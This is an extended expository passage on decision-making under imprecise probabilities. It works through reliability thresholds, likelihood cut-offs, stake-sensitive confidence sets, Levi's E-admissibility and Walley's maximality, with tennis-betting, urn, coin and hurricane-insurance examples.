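If the candidate distributions have probabilities, Miss Julie can average them and maximise expected utility, so she doesn't need a threshold. The four possible chances for match B are 0.3 with reliability 0.1, 0.45 with 0.3, 0.5 with 0.4, and 0.7 with 0.2. Weighted by reliability, they average 0.505. A bet that wins 30 or loses 20 is then worth 50 × 0.505 − 20 = 5.25, so she should take it. With a threshold of 0.1, she admits all four and declines because the bet has a negative expected value when the chance is 0.3.

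The threshold also makes Miss Julie ignore most of what she knows about reliability. Suppose the candidate 0.3 had a reliability of 0.7 and the other three had 0.1 each. The weighted average would fall to 0.375 and the bet would be worth −1.25. Someone who averages would accept the bet in the original case and decline it here. With a threshold of 0.1, Miss Julie declines in both cases, because once a candidate reaches the threshold, its reliability no longer matters.

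Levi gives a case in which averaging is clearly right. Suppose tennis ability is genetic, and Miss Julie knows of a random process that determines the strength of the two players in match B. For any number *p*, the process is as likely to give the first player a chance *p* of winning as a chance 1 − *p*. Although she knows nothing about these particular players, she knows that the chance of the first player winning a match set up this way is 0.5. Direct inference then requires her to use 0.5, just as in match A. If the process picks 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 with equal chances, the bet has an expected value of 5, whereas judging it by the worst of the three values gives −7.5.

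Gärdenfors and Sahlin could reply that the chance in this case is 0.5, so she should admit only that distribution. But on Weirich's account, they treat chances as relative to the information that someone could practically obtain. If anyone could look up the players' past results, she would have to admit all three values again and decline a bet she knows is favourable on average. Not knowing the chance therefore justifies giving up the single distribution only if she also cannot say how probable the different chances are.

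In match B as Gärdenfors and Sahlin intended it, Miss Julie knows of no such process. Under the principle of insufficient reason, she would treat every chance as equally probable, but Levi rejects that principle and assumes that Gärdenfors and Sahlin do too. He thinks she may assign exact probabilities to the chance hypotheses but doesn't have to. If she doesn't, she has a set of credal distributions over the possible chances.

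One of his examples shows the difference. Every chance of winning from 0 to 1 is possible, and an even spread of confidence over these chances would have a density of 1 everywhere. Miss Julie permits any spread whose density stays between 1/2 and 3/2. Her lowest credal probability of a win is 3/8, which comes from putting as much confidence as she can on the chances below one half. Her highest is 5/8. Someone offers her a bet that wins 7/8 or loses 1/8. Its expected value is at least 3/8 − 1/8 = 1/4 under every distribution she permits, so she should accept it. But if she compares worst cases over the chances themselves, she must consider a chance of 0, where the expected value is −1/8, and she refuses.

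Levi leaves out the threshold here, which Gärdenfors and Sahlin could use to drop the worst chances. They would have to drop every chance below 1/8, where the bet breaks even. Under the spreads that Miss Julie permits, the probability that the chance is below 1/8 lies between 1/16 and 3/16. She would therefore have to take an epistemic risk of up to about 19% to justify a bet that all her credal distributions already favour.

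### What the average leaves out

Sahlin became interested in second-order probabilities partly because he thought that people who share a probability can face different risks. Hansson measures the difference with an example much like Popper's untested penny. A coin found among a dead cardsharp's belongings may always land tails (probability 0.25), be fair (0.5) or always land heads (0.25). Hansson proposes two measures of how widely the possible chances are spread, each running from 0 to 1. Both give 0.5 for the cardsharp's coin and 0 for a coin that we know to be fair.

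The average leaves out this spread. But as with Popper's penny, the spread doesn't change the expected utility of a bet on a single toss. Hansson deliberately leaves decision rules aside. Weirich thinks that many chance hypotheses can sometimes be reduced to one subjective distribution good enough for making decisions. He doubts that rationality requires everyone to dislike the remaining uncertainty as much as the maximin step assumes.

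Halldén offers several reasons why the two levels often can't be merged into one number. The best is that real second-order judgments are incomplete. Suppose a doctor tells a patient that about 1% of people have died from an operation, and adds that newer techniques may have improved the odds. The patient now has a reason not to rely on the 1%, but no second number to combine with it. More generally, someone may accept a minimum probability for a hypothesis and another for its negation without the two adding up to 1.

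This shows that a single average isn't required, but it doesn't justify a cut-off. Suppose Miss Julie will say only that the chances 0.9 and 0.1 each have a probability of at least 0.3. Then *x* can be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, and her probability of a win can be anything from 0.34 to 0.66. She has a set of averages, as Levi recommends, and both hypotheses contribute to it.

Halldén also thinks that the second judgment usually rests on new evidence. If the patient learns that the local surgeon has never performed the operation, she should discard the 1% rather than average it with a figure that takes this into account, because the 1% ignores something she now knows. This is a good reason to replace an old opinion with a new one. But several chance hypotheses may remain once she has used all her evidence, and she can still ask why she shouldn't average them.

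He credits Sahlin with noticing that merging the two levels requires probability to mean the same thing at both. The point has some force against Woodbury's original argument, but much less against Levi's repaired version, where chances and credal probabilities have different meanings and direct inference connects them. Sahlin returned to the subject in *On higher order beliefs* (1993), a decade after his exchange with Levi.

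Sometimes the second judgment is about whether an estimate will last. Halldén imagines a district attorney who has had a local hoodlum arrested and still has twenty witnesses to question, any of whom might provide an alibi. She wonders how likely her present estimate of his guilt is to survive their testimony, not how likely it is to be right. This judgment gives her nothing to average. The low odds of survival are a reason to question the witnesses before she acts, but not a reason to assume the worst if she has to act today. An estimate can also last just because no new evidence arrives, as would happen if all the witnesses left town.

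### A ranking without numbers

A defender of the threshold can also say that ρ only ranks the distributions by reliability. If Miss Julie knows that one distribution is more reliable than another but not by how much, she has no weights to average with. Halldén reports a reason Sahlin gave for doubting exact weights. We usually measure someone's confidence by the bets she will accept, but a bet that the chance of a win is 0.9 may never be settled, because we learn only who won the match. Halldén replies that people test and confirm claims about probability, and that the subjects in Goldsmith and Sahlin's experiments had no trouble with imaginary stakes. His reply makes second-order probabilities meaningful, but it hardly shows that people have precise ones.

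Even so, an ordering alone can narrow the range of averages enough to settle a choice. Suppose we know only the order of the four chances for match B, with 0.5 the most reliable, followed by 0.45, 0.7 and 0.3. If more reliable means more probable, Miss Julie can use any weights consistent with this order. The lowest average is 0.475, from dividing all the weight equally between the top two, and the highest is 0.55, from dividing it equally among the top three. The bet that wins 30 or loses 20 is then worth between 3.75 and 7.5, so she should take it whichever weights she uses. If she compared worst cases over all four chances, she would decline it.

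The reply works only if "more reliable" doesn't mean "more probable". Miss Julie could instead rank the chances by how well they fit the results she has seen. If the first player won six of the last ten matches between the two, and the chance of winning stayed the same throughout, a chance of 0.6 gives that record a probability of about 0.25, a chance of 0.5 about 0.21, and a chance of 0.25 less than 0.02. These figures rank the three hypotheses, but they are probabilities of the record, not of the hypotheses. To turn them into weights for an average, she would need to know how probable each hypothesis was before the matches, and she may not have the evidence to determine that.

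This is close to what Gärdenfors and Sahlin seem to want when they cite careful statistical testing as a source of reliability. It lets Miss Julie drop the chance of 0.25 because it fits the record badly, and it gives Levi no value of *x* to work with. She could still drop the correct chance by mistake, but the ranking alone doesn't determine how probable that mistake is.

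## Setting the cut-off

Miss Julie can rank the possible chances by how well they fit a player's record, but she still has to decide how poor the fit must be before she ignores one. Gärdenfors and Sahlin let this depend on how much epistemic risk she is willing to take. Richard Bradley (2025) objects in *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain* that prevailing theories take the size of the admitted set as given, although the decision maker has to work it out before she can choose reasonably.

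Later writers have made the cut-off more definite. Some compare each distribution with the one that best predicted the data. Others admit more distributions when more is at stake.

### Keep what predicts nearly as well as the best

The likelihood of a distribution is the probability it gives to the data that actually came in. If a player has the same chance *p* of winning every match, the likelihood of *p* after a particular sequence of 6 wins and 4 defeats is $p^6(1-p)^4$. This is highest at 0.6, the share of matches the player won. Dividing by the highest value gives a *relative likelihood* between 0 and 1, which can serve as the reliability ρ. The decision maker picks a number α and admits *p* only if

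$$\frac{L(p)}{\max_q L(q)}\ge\alpha$$

so α is now the reliability threshold. Epstein and Schneider (2007), in *Learning Under Ambiguity*, combined a test of this kind with maximin expected utility.

Take the bet that wins 30 or loses 20, which Miss Julie accepts only if every admitted chance is at least 0.4.

| Record | α | Lowest surviving chance | Lowest expected utility | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
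| 6 wins in 10 | 0.15 | 0.30 | −4.9 | Decline |
| 60 wins in 100 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 5.1 | Accept |
| 60 wins in 100 | 0.0001 | 0.39 | −0.6 | Decline |

After ten matches, a chance of 0.4 has a relative likelihood of 0.44, meaning that it fits the record 44% as well as 0.6 does. This is well above an α of 0.15, so 0.4 is kept. After a hundred matches with the same success rate, its relative likelihood is only about 0.0003. An α of 0.15 now excludes it, but an α of 0.0001 still keeps it, along with chances slightly below it.

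Each value of α corresponds to an error rate, which makes the choice less arbitrary. Epstein and Schneider point out that when every candidate is a single exact value, the survivors are the values that a standard statistical test, the likelihood-ratio test, does not reject when its critical value is −2 ln α. For α = 0.15 this is 3.79, close to the 3.84 that statisticians use for a 5% risk of rejecting a true hypothesis. So in a large sample, Miss Julie will drop the correct chance about one time in twenty, whatever that chance is. With α = 0.0001 she will drop it less than once in 50,000 times.

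This error rate differs from the epistemic risk *R*, which is the probability, given what she knows, that she has dropped the correct chance. She can calculate the error rate without assigning probabilities to the hypotheses. But it measures how often the method goes wrong over many records, and she wants to know whether it has gone wrong with this one. If she reruns the test after every match, she is also more likely to drop the correct chance at some point.

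### How much difference α makes

Epstein and Schneider apply their model to an investor who estimates the average return on shares from *t* months of data. If $\bar r$ is the average so far and σ measures how much returns vary from month to month, the lowest average return that survives is approximately

$$\bar r-\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt t}\sqrt{-2\ln\alpha}$$

Large changes in α have modest effects because α enters through the square root of a logarithm. Lowering α from 0.15 to 0.0001 divides it by 1,500 but only slightly more than doubles the margin below the average. In the tennis example, if the player keeps winning three matches in every five, Miss Julie starts accepting the bet after 25 matches when α is 0.15 and after 115 when it is 0.0001.

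Between 25 and 115 matches, though, α alone determines her decision, and close to the boundary a single result can change it. With α at 0.15, she declines if the player has won 12 of 20 matches and accepts if the player has won 13.

Any yes-or-no rule must switch from one verdict to the other at some point. When the candidates form an unbroken range, the lowest expected utility changes smoothly with α, so it is 0 at the switch, and by her own rule Miss Julie is indifferent there. A short list of candidates is worse because the lowest expected utility can jump. With the four possible chances for match B, a small rise in the threshold took it from well below 0 to well above it. Even with an unbroken range, she may decline a good bet. After 12 wins in 20, the best-fitting chance is 0.6, and if that is correct, she has declined a bet worth 10.

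In the long run, α matters less than whether the thing she is estimating stays fixed. Epstein and Schneider separate the constant features of a situation, which she can hope to learn, from features that vary in ways she doesn't understand. In one of their thought experiments, somebody draws one ball from each of a series of urns, each holding five balls. One of the five is the same colour in every urn, and a single coin toss at the start determined whether it would be black or white. A different administrator for each urn chooses the other four balls and has to include at least one of each colour.

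If the share of black draws settles anywhere other than one half, she eventually becomes sure of the coin ball's colour. This happens for any α above 0, and sooner when α is higher. But she never learns how the next administrator will choose. If the coin ball is black, the chance of drawing black from the next urn lies between 0.4 and 0.8, and more data cannot narrow this range.

Suppose Miss Julie thinks that a tennis player's form on the day can move the chance of winning by up to 0.25 in either direction from a fixed level of 0.6. After thousands of matches she will know the fixed level well, but the lowest chance she admits for the next match will still be about 0.35, so she will decline the bet whatever α she uses.

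In the model, by contrast, ambiguity about a single unchanging urn disappears with enough data. *Bayesian learning with multiple priors and nonvanishing ambiguity* uses a different plausibility test, under which some ambiguity may remain, because people in experiments continued to violate expected utility theory. The choice of test can therefore matter more than the choice of α. Epstein and Schneider acknowledge that they have no axioms for their test, and defend it as a plausible account of how people learn in complicated situations.

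### Learning from complete ignorance

A relative cut-off also overcomes belief inertia, the inability to learn from a starting set of probabilities that runs from 0 to 1. Standard updating, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, removes only the distributions that gave the evidence a probability of 0. In *Learning by Ignoring the Most Wrong*, Seamus Bradley (2022) proposes also removing any distribution that gave the evidence less than α times the highest probability that any distribution in the set gave it.

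In the earlier example, where the evidence was ten times as likely if the hypothesis was true, an α of 0.15 removes every starting probability below about 0.056. After updating, the remaining probabilities run from 0.37 to 1, so she has learned something despite starting from complete ignorance. Coherence is the consistency that protects people from combinations of bets that together guarantee a loss, and Bradley concedes that the new rule satisfies only a weaker form of it.

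Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance*, think the drawback is too great. Their main test case is an agent with α = 0.75, whose starting distributions give heads a probability anywhere from 0.01 to 0.99. The agent sees one toss land heads, so the cut-off is 0.75 × 0.99, or about 0.74. After that single toss, it rules out a fair coin, and even a coin with a 70% chance of heads, although both gave heads a probability of at least 0.5.

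An α of 0.5 would keep the fair coin, but it would rule out a fair die after one roll. Any α above 0 would rule out a fair lottery after one draw if there were enough tickets. With 1,000 tickets, the winning ticket had a probability of 0.001 of winning if the lottery was fair, but a probability of 1 if somebody rigged the draw in its favour.

Nobody would have proposed that hypothesis before the draw. Likelihood measures how well a hypothesis predicts the result, so a hypothesis made to fit the result always does best. Someone could likewise propose that the tennis player was certain to win each of the six matches she won and certain to lose each of the four she lost. Compared with this perfect prediction, even a steady chance of 0.6 has a relative likelihood of about 0.001. A cut-off based on likelihood therefore needs a list of hypotheses drawn up without looking at the data. Another solution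 is to consider prior plausibility, as in designs for AI agents that apply the cut-off to posterior probability.

Peden and colleagues consider lowering α when a decision problem has many possible outcomes. They object that α could then no longer reflect the decision maker's taste for epistemic risk or vary with the stakes.

Two of their other objections depend on how their agent sets the cut-off. It sets its lowest probability for heads at α times its highest, and separately does the same for tails. If it starts with every possible bias, it still admits a probability of 0.75 for heads after 200 heads in a row. After three heads in four tosses, its lowest probability is above 0.7 for both heads and tails. It will therefore pay 0.6 for a ticket worth 1 if the next toss lands heads and another 0.6 for the same ticket on tails, so it is certain to lose 0.2. Epstein and Schneider's test avoids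 both problems when it compares fixed biases against the whole record. With the same α, 200 heads in a row would leave only biases above 0.998. The agent would also value both tickets using the same biases, and any bias that makes heads likely makes tails unlikely.

Peden and colleagues also simulated a betting game. In each of 1,000 rounds, the players saw four more tosses of a coin and could then bet on heads, bet on tails or abstain, on terms that varied. The player who used the cut did no better than one who updated a set without it. When the coin was strongly biased, both earned less than a Bayesian who had started by treating every bias as equally probable. But a player who used confidence intervals, a classical way of leaving out values that fit the data badly, did about as well as the Bayesian. This suggests that the problem was how the first player made the cut. The player who used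 confidence intervals gave three quarters of the weight to the best case and one quarter to the worst, so the result doesn't support maximin.

### A preference for the unknown urn

Heyen (2014) found that under common conditions, a decision maker who uses Epstein and Schneider's test prefers an ambiguous bet to the same bet with known odds, even though their model is supposed to represent people who avoid ambiguity.

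Two urns show how this can happen. Each holds five balls, and a coin toss has decided the colour of one of them. The decision maker knows that the other four are two black and two white in the first urn, but she knows only that they include at least one of each colour in the second. She draws a ball from each urn, sees that both are black and puts them back. The probability that the next ball from the first urn is black is now 0.52.

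For the second urn she has three theories: one, two or three of the four balls are black. Allowing for the coin ball, the probability of the black draw was 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 under these theories, respectively. With α = 0.75, she keeps only the third theory, under which the probability of another black draw is about 0.71. She would therefore rather bet on black from the second urn, though she knows less about it. With α = 0.15, she keeps all three theories and her lowest probability for black is 0.33, so she prefers the first urn.

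A high α makes the decision-maker treat the explanation that best fits the data as the only one. Heyen offers two modifications to prevent this. In the two-urn case, lowering α is enough, but she then takes longer to accept good bets.

### Distributions dropped too early

A player with a 40% chance of winning each match has about a 1% chance of winning the first five. If the player does win all five, an α of 0.15 leaves only chances above 68%. If Miss Julie permanently deleted the lower chances, she would keep accepting the bet however many matches the player lost afterwards.

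Epstein and Schneider avoid this by testing the full list again after every observation, so that theories can return. After 6 wins in 10 matches, a chance of 0.25 has a relative likelihood of 0.06 and drops out. If the player loses the next two matches, its relative likelihood rises to 0.18, and Miss Julie admits it again. When she tests fixed chances this way, the order of the results makes no difference. If she deleted chances permanently after each match, a run of wins at the start would count for more than the same run at the end.

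To retest, she has to keep all the evidence and the full list of distributions, including those she has rejected. Retesting covers only the distributions on the list. She also cannot tell from a relative test that the list is inadequate, because the best candidate always has a relative likelihood of 1, however badly it predicts.

### Higher stakes, larger sets

Epstein and Schneider's α stays the same whether a bet is for pocket money or for a house. Brian Hill's *Confidence and decision* (2013) starts from the maxim that the higher the stakes of a decision, the more confidence a probability judgment needs to count in it.

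Hill represents confidence with a nested family of sets of distributions, which he calls a *confidence ranking*. The smallest set expresses precise judgments that the person holds with little confidence, and larger sets express vaguer judgments that she holds with more confidence. She uses a small set when little is at stake and a large one when a lot is, and then applies a rule such as maximin expected utility to that set.

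Relative likelihood can supply the nested family, because lowering α only adds distributions. Suppose Miss Julie has seen 60 wins in 100 matches. She uses the α = 0.15 set for small bets and the α = 0.0001 set for very large ones. She accepts a bet that wins 30 or loses 20, since its lowest expected utility is 5.1. She declines a bet that wins 30,000 or loses 20,000, even though the odds are the same, because the larger set includes a winning chance of about 0.387, which gives the bet an expected utility of about −640.

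Neither expected utility nor maximin with a fixed admitted set can give this pattern, because multiplying every utility by 1,000 multiplies the value of each option by 1,000 and leaves their order unchanged. People often decline large bets because they value extra money less as they get richer, but utilities already reflect this. On Hill's approach, Miss Julie also has reason to decline because her evidence isn't good enough for a bet of this size.

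Hill defends this as a standard of rationality in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making* (2018) and claims that it compares well with other alternatives to the Bayesian view. In *Incomplete preferences and confidence* (2016), he also develops a version in which a person whose confidence doesn't match the stakes has no determinate preference. Miss Julie would then prefer neither to take the large bet nor to decline it, and would need some other way to decide.

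On this approach, she can reconsider a distribution without new evidence. She ignores the chance of 0.387 when a bet is small and considers it when a bet is large. She still has to change the sets when she learns something. Hill (2022) explains how someone should revise beliefs held with different degrees of confidence when evidence goes against them.

### Pricing hurricane insurance

Severe hurricanes are rare, so insurers have little data about them and rely on models to estimate their losses. According to Richard Bradley, the usual pricing methods ignore the resulting ambiguity. *Making confident decisions with model ensembles* (Roussos, Bradley and Frigg, 2021) applies the confidence approach to this problem. It shows how an insurer can turn a collection of models into nested sets of predictions, some more specific than others. In related work, *Catastrophe Models and Insurance Decision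 Making under Ambiguity* adds a *cautiousness index* for the insurer. This index and the confidence grading together determine which set the insurer should use.

The choice of set affects the price an insurer has to charge. Suppose, using invented figures, that an insurer will have to pay 100 million if a severe hurricane hits a certain town next year. The models it trusts most put the probability between 1% and 1.2%. A wider group of models gives a range from 0.8% to 1.6%, and the whole collection gives 0.5% to 2.5%. To cover its expected loss under every admitted distribution, the insurer has to charge at least 1.2 million with the smallest set, 1.6 million with the middle one and 2.5 million with the largest. It might use the smallest set if it could pay the claim out of a year's profits, but it has good reason to use the largest if the claim would bankrupt it.

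With only three sets, the premium jumps by 0.9 million when the insurer moves from the middle set to the largest, and a slightly larger liability could trigger that move. More finely graded sets would let the premium rise gradually, but the insurer may have no good basis for distinguishing them.

A likelihood cut-off would be little help here. If the town has gone 50 years without a severe hurricane, a yearly probability of 2.5% makes that record 36% as likely as a probability of 0.5% does, so an α of 0.15 keeps both. The insurer needs another reason to trust one group of models more than another. Agreement among many models is a weak reason if they share data and assumptions.

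### Who decides what is at stake

The insurer's shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, while policyholders with unpaid claims may lose their homes. An insurer that considers only the shareholders could therefore use a smaller set of probability distributions and charge less, which would put policyholders at greater risk. Someone has to decide whose losses count, because this cannot be worked out from the models.

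Stakes also need to be measured against a fixed reference. Multiplying all utilities by 1,000 may only change the units, and that shouldn't affect any choice. Miss Julie could, for example, measure a possible loss as a share of everything she owns, which stays the same whatever the units.

It is also unclear whether to measure the stakes for a whole decision or for each option. Suppose she measures them by the worst outcome of any available option. A bookmaker has offered her the small bet and now adds the option of betting her house on the same match at terrible odds. She would never take it, but adding it raises the stakes and enlarges her admitted set, so she declines the small bet she was about to accept.

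If she instead measures the stakes of each bet separately, the bookmaker can split the large bet into 1,000 small ones on the same match. Each has a lowest expected utility of 5.1, so she accepts them all. She then stands to win 30,000 or lose 20,000, exactly as in the large bet she declined. To avoid this, she would have to treat the 1,000 offers as a single decision.

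## Keep only options that are best under some admitted distribution

Hill varies the set of admitted distributions with the stakes and can then choose by comparing worst cases, as Gärdenfors and Sahlin do. Levi compares worst cases only among options that are E-admissible, meaning best under at least one admitted distribution. He proposed this test in 1974 and made it part of a larger theory of belief and choice in *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980).

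The test existed before Levi named it. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, credits it to both Levi and the British statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1952. On the usual interpretation, Good thought that people have exact probabilities but cannot fully identify them. The test is then common sense, because an option that is best under none of the candidate distributions cannot be best under the true one. Savage came close to the same idea in his 1954 book when discussing how a group should choose together. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2003), in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, see a precursor of Levi's rule in Savage's rejection of one of the group's options.

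Levi needs a different justification because he denies that one of the distributions is the true one. In his view, someone who allows herself to use several distributions has ruled out only the options that are not best under any of them, and expected utility does not settle which of the remaining options she should choose.

### Levi's procedure

The chooser starts with a set of probability distributions and a set of utility functions, since she may be undecided about both how likely the outcomes are and how much she values them. In *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, Levi (1999) pairs every admitted distribution with every admitted utility function. An option is E-admissible if it is best, or tied for best, under at least one pair.

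Pairing every admitted probability with every admitted utility can make options E-admissible that seem to have no support. Suppose the fruit grower is torn between two outlooks. In the first, frost has a probability of 0.2 and covering the trees is worth 6. In the second, frost has a probability of 0.5, but she minds the labour more, so covering is worth only 3. In both, bare trees are worth 10 on a mild night and 0 in a frost. Leaving them bare has the higher expected utility in each outlook, by 8 to 6 in the first and 5 to 3 in the second. But if she combines the second probability with the first utility, covering wins by 6 to 5, so it is E-admissible too. Levi regards a related objection from Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish as serious, though he thinks he can answer it.

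When several options pass, Levi next advises keeping them open if possible. If the grower can wait an hour before deciding, and waiting is E-admissible, she should wait. Levi says this step rarely matters in gambling and similar practical decisions, so he usually leaves it out.

She then applies the security rule and takes the surviving option whose worst case is best. If two options tie, she can compare their second-worst cases, and so on.

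Miss Julie can use this procedure to price a ticket that pays 1 if the first player wins match B. Suppose her admitted probabilities run from 3/8 to 5/8. If the ticket costs less than 3/8, buying is best under every admitted distribution, so she must buy. If it costs more than 5/8, she must refuse. At any price in between, each option is best under some admitted distribution. She then refuses, because buying could lose her the price and refusing loses nothing. By the same reasoning, if she is asked to sell the ticket, she sells only for more than 5/8. A strict Bayesian with a probability of 1/2 would buy at any price below 1/2 and sell at any price above it.

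The security rule depends on what she counts as a possible outcome. When she bets on Ellsberg's urn, she might count only winning and losing the prize. Every bet can lose, so they all tie on security. Or she might count each possible mix of marbles as a case, and value a bet by its expected utility given that mix. The security rule then compares the same worst cases as maximin expected utility, so she makes Ellsberg's two choices.

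In a footnote to his 1974 paper, Levi favoured the first way of counting. When Gärdenfors and Sahlin objected that his theory could not account for Ellsberg's pattern, he replied that he had withdrawn the footnote in 1978. He now thought that the choice between the two ways of counting depends on a person's values, so reasonable people can differ about it. By 1999 he required only E-admissibility of everyone. He had made the security rule optional too, and said that someone might use a different second step.

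### Where the admitted set comes from

In *Indeterminate Probability and Change of View*, Levi (2002) argues that a person's admitted set depends on more than evidence. It depends on her full beliefs, which are everything she is currently certain of, and on her *confirmational commitment*, which is her standard for which distributions to permit given any full beliefs she might come to hold. Her admitted set therefore changes when she learns something, and it can also change when she revises the standard.

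If she learns something and keeps her standard, she updates each distribution in the usual way. Suppose urn C holds 90 black balls and 10 white ones, and urn D holds 10 black and 90 white. Someone draws a ball from one of the urns, and it is black. If her probabilities for urn C ran from 0.2 to 0.8 before the draw, they now run from about 0.69 to 0.97. If they ran from 0 to 1, the draw does not narrow the range.

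This is belief inertia, and Levi accepts it. He uses the two-urn example to argue against Henry Kyburg, whose theory would let her escape the inertia. A ball counts as a winner if it is black and from C, or white and from D. The chance of drawing a winner is 0.9 whichever urn the ball comes from, and Kyburg would keep this 0.9 even after she sees that the ball is black. But a black winner must have come from C, so one draw would take her from complete ignorance about the urn to a probability of exactly 0.9 that it is C. Levi thinks she doesn't have enough information to justify that precision. The same objection applies to Seamus Bradley's proposal to drop the starting probabilities that predicted the evidence worst.

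Revising the standard is harder to explain. Savage and other strict Bayesians let a person start from any exact distribution she likes. Suppose she doubts her choice and considers another. If she simply switches, she assumes the answer to the question she wanted to examine. Levi says she must first permit both distributions. Strict Bayesians forbid permitting more than one, which Levi compares to forbidding someone to suspend judgment about a hypothesis when logic favours neither side.

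At the opposite extreme, she could always permit every distribution that the rules of probability and her knowledge of chances allow, but Levi rejects this as excessive scepticism. She may narrow the set for good reasons, but his 2002 paper gives no general method for doing so. He says only that narrowing it is often a decision that depends on the inquirer's goals. He can't use the reliability ranking to narrow it, since he denies that credal distributions can be more or less reliable.

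### Six bets on a coin

Troffaes uses an example to compare the decision rules. A coin lands heads with a probability somewhere between 0.28 and 0.7, and the chooser must take one of six options. The second and third columns give each option's utility for heads and tails.

| Option | Heads | Tails | Lowest expected utility | Highest expected utility | Maximality | E-admissibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
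| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 | Keep | Keep |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 | 2.88 | Keep | Keep |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 | Keep | Keep |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 | 2.30 | Drop | Drop |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | Keep | Drop |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 | Drop | Drop |

Maximin expected utility selects option 5, which has the highest figure in the fourth column. Let *p* be the probability of heads. Option 2 is best when *p* is below 0.4, option 3 when it is between 0.4 and 2/3, and option 1 when it is above 2/3, so only these three are E-admissible. Levi's security rule then picks option 3, whether the chooser compares worst outcomes (2 for option 3, 0 for the other two) or lowest expected utilities.

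With only two states, she can find all this by drawing six straight lines. With more states she needs a computer, but the task for each option is simple. To test option *a*, she looks for an admitted distribution *p* that satisfies

$$\sum_s p(s)\,\bigl[u(a,s)-u(b,s)\bigr]\ge 0\quad\text{for every rival } b$$

The unknowns are the probabilities *p*(*s*), and each appears only multiplied by a fixed number. If the limits on the admitted set have the same form, such as "the third state has a probability of at most 0.3", the test is a linear programming problem, which standard software solves quickly. Utkin and Augustin (2005), in *Powerful algorithms for decision making under partial prior information*, write the test so that the program maximizes the sum of the probabilities, which is capped at 1. The option passes if the sum reaches 1.

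Option 5 matches or beats option 2 only if 2.35 ≥ 4(1 − *p*), so *p* must be at least 0.4125. It matches or beats option 3 only if 2.35 ≥ 2 + *p*, so *p* can be at most 0.35. No value of *p* meets both conditions, so option 5 fails.

A hundred options need a hundred such programs, but a quick first check can reduce the number. The chooser can drop any option whose highest expected utility is below another option's lowest, because it could never pass the full test. For example, option 4 can be dropped because its highest expected utility is 2.30 and option 5's lowest is 2.35.

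Ties can also let a worse option pass. Suppose she knows nothing about a coin's bias and can bet £1 on the next toss landing heads or, for the same prize, on all of the next ten tosses landing heads. The second bet never pays unless the first does, but it passes because the two bets tie if the coin is certain to land heads or certain to land tails. Troffaes avoids this by first removing any option if another does at least as well in every state and better in at least one.

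### Why the set has to be convex

Utkin and Augustin suggest a shortcut in a footnote, but it fails in Troffaes's example. They suggest that if the corners of the admitted set are known, the distributions that support an option are just the averages of the corners where it is best. In Troffaes's example, the corners are 0.28 and 0.7. Option 2 beats option 3 at 0.28 and option 1 beats it at 0.7, so the shortcut would exclude option 3, even though it has the most support.

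For the same reason, convexity matters more to Levi than to Gärdenfors and Sahlin. Adding averages of the distributions already in a set doesn't change which options maximin selects, but it can change which are E-admissible. Someone who admits only the probabilities 0.28 and 0.7 must reject option 3, but may choose it if they also admit every probability in between.

Levi requires the averages because he thinks a person who is undecided between two distributions should not rule out compromises between them. On his account of how people change their minds, someone who retreats to a position that includes 0.28 and 0.7 but not 0.5 has already rejected an opinion that further inquiry might favour.

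The main drawback of requiring convexity is that averaging distributions can lose independence judgments that they all share. Sometimes this is appropriate, as with two tosses of Popper's untested penny. But suppose someone is sure that rain in Lund and a bus strike in Verona are unrelated. An average of her distributions can still treat them as dependent, and Levi requires her to permit that average. Schervish and colleagues, including Levi, acknowledge that convexity is controversial, and they avoid the dispute by assuming a single definite utility function.

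### Comparing two options at a time

*Maximality*, a rule the statistician Peter Walley endorsed in 1991, compares options in pairs. It drops an option if some rival has a higher expected utility under every admitted distribution, and keeps it otherwise.

In Troffaes's example, option 1 beats option 6 whenever *p* is below 0.75, which covers the whole range, so option 6 is eliminated. Option 5 beats option 4 everywhere, so option 4 is eliminated too. No single rival beats option 5 everywhere, but option 2 beats it when *p* is below 0.4125 and option 3 beats it when *p* is above 0.35, so at least one of them beats it at every *p* in the range. Pairwise comparison still keeps option 5 because it considers only one rival at a time.

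The two rules differ only in the order of two phrases:

$$\text{Maximality: for every rival } b \text{ there is an admitted } p \text{ with } EU_p(a)\ge EU_p(b)$$

$$\text{E-admissibility: there is an admitted } p \text{ with } EU_p(a)\ge EU_p(b) \text{ for every rival } b$$

Under maximality, we can defend an option against each rival using a different admitted distribution. For example, we can defend option 5 against option 2 by assuming that heads is fairly likely, and against option 3 by assuming that it isn't. E-admissibility requires us to use the same distribution against every rival. Every E-admissible option is also maximal (apart from complications over ties), and the two rules agree when there are only two options.

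Maximality is not easier to compute than E-admissibility, even though it only compares options in pairs. According to Troffaes, *n* options require *n*² − *n* comparisons, each a separate linear program. For a hundred options, maximality therefore takes 9,900 linear programs, while E-admissibility takes a hundred somewhat larger ones.

### The case for E-admissibility

Levi's basic argument is an analogy with belief. Just as nobody should judge a proposition true after ruling out the possibility that it is true, nobody should choose an option after ruling out every probability distribution under which it would be best.

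He also objects that maximality discards information about utility. Suppose option 5 pays 2.45 for certain instead of 2.35. It is now the best option when *p* is between about 0.39 and 0.45, so it becomes E-admissible, and the security rule then selects it over option 3. Maximality still keeps the same four options, because the higher payoff doesn't change which options beat which across all admitted values of *p*. Levi uses a different pair of examples and concludes that maximality leaves out something a reasonable person would care about. I think a defender of maximality would have to accept this description but could deny that it is a fault in a rule meant only to weed out bad options.

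Troffaes adds an argument from randomising. If the chooser takes option 2 with 20% probability and option 3 with 80%, her expected utility is 2.4 whichever way the coin lands. That is more than option 5's 2.35, so perhaps option 5 should not count as a good choice. This criticism does not apply to any E-admissible option, because a mixture of rivals cannot do better than the best of them under any distribution.

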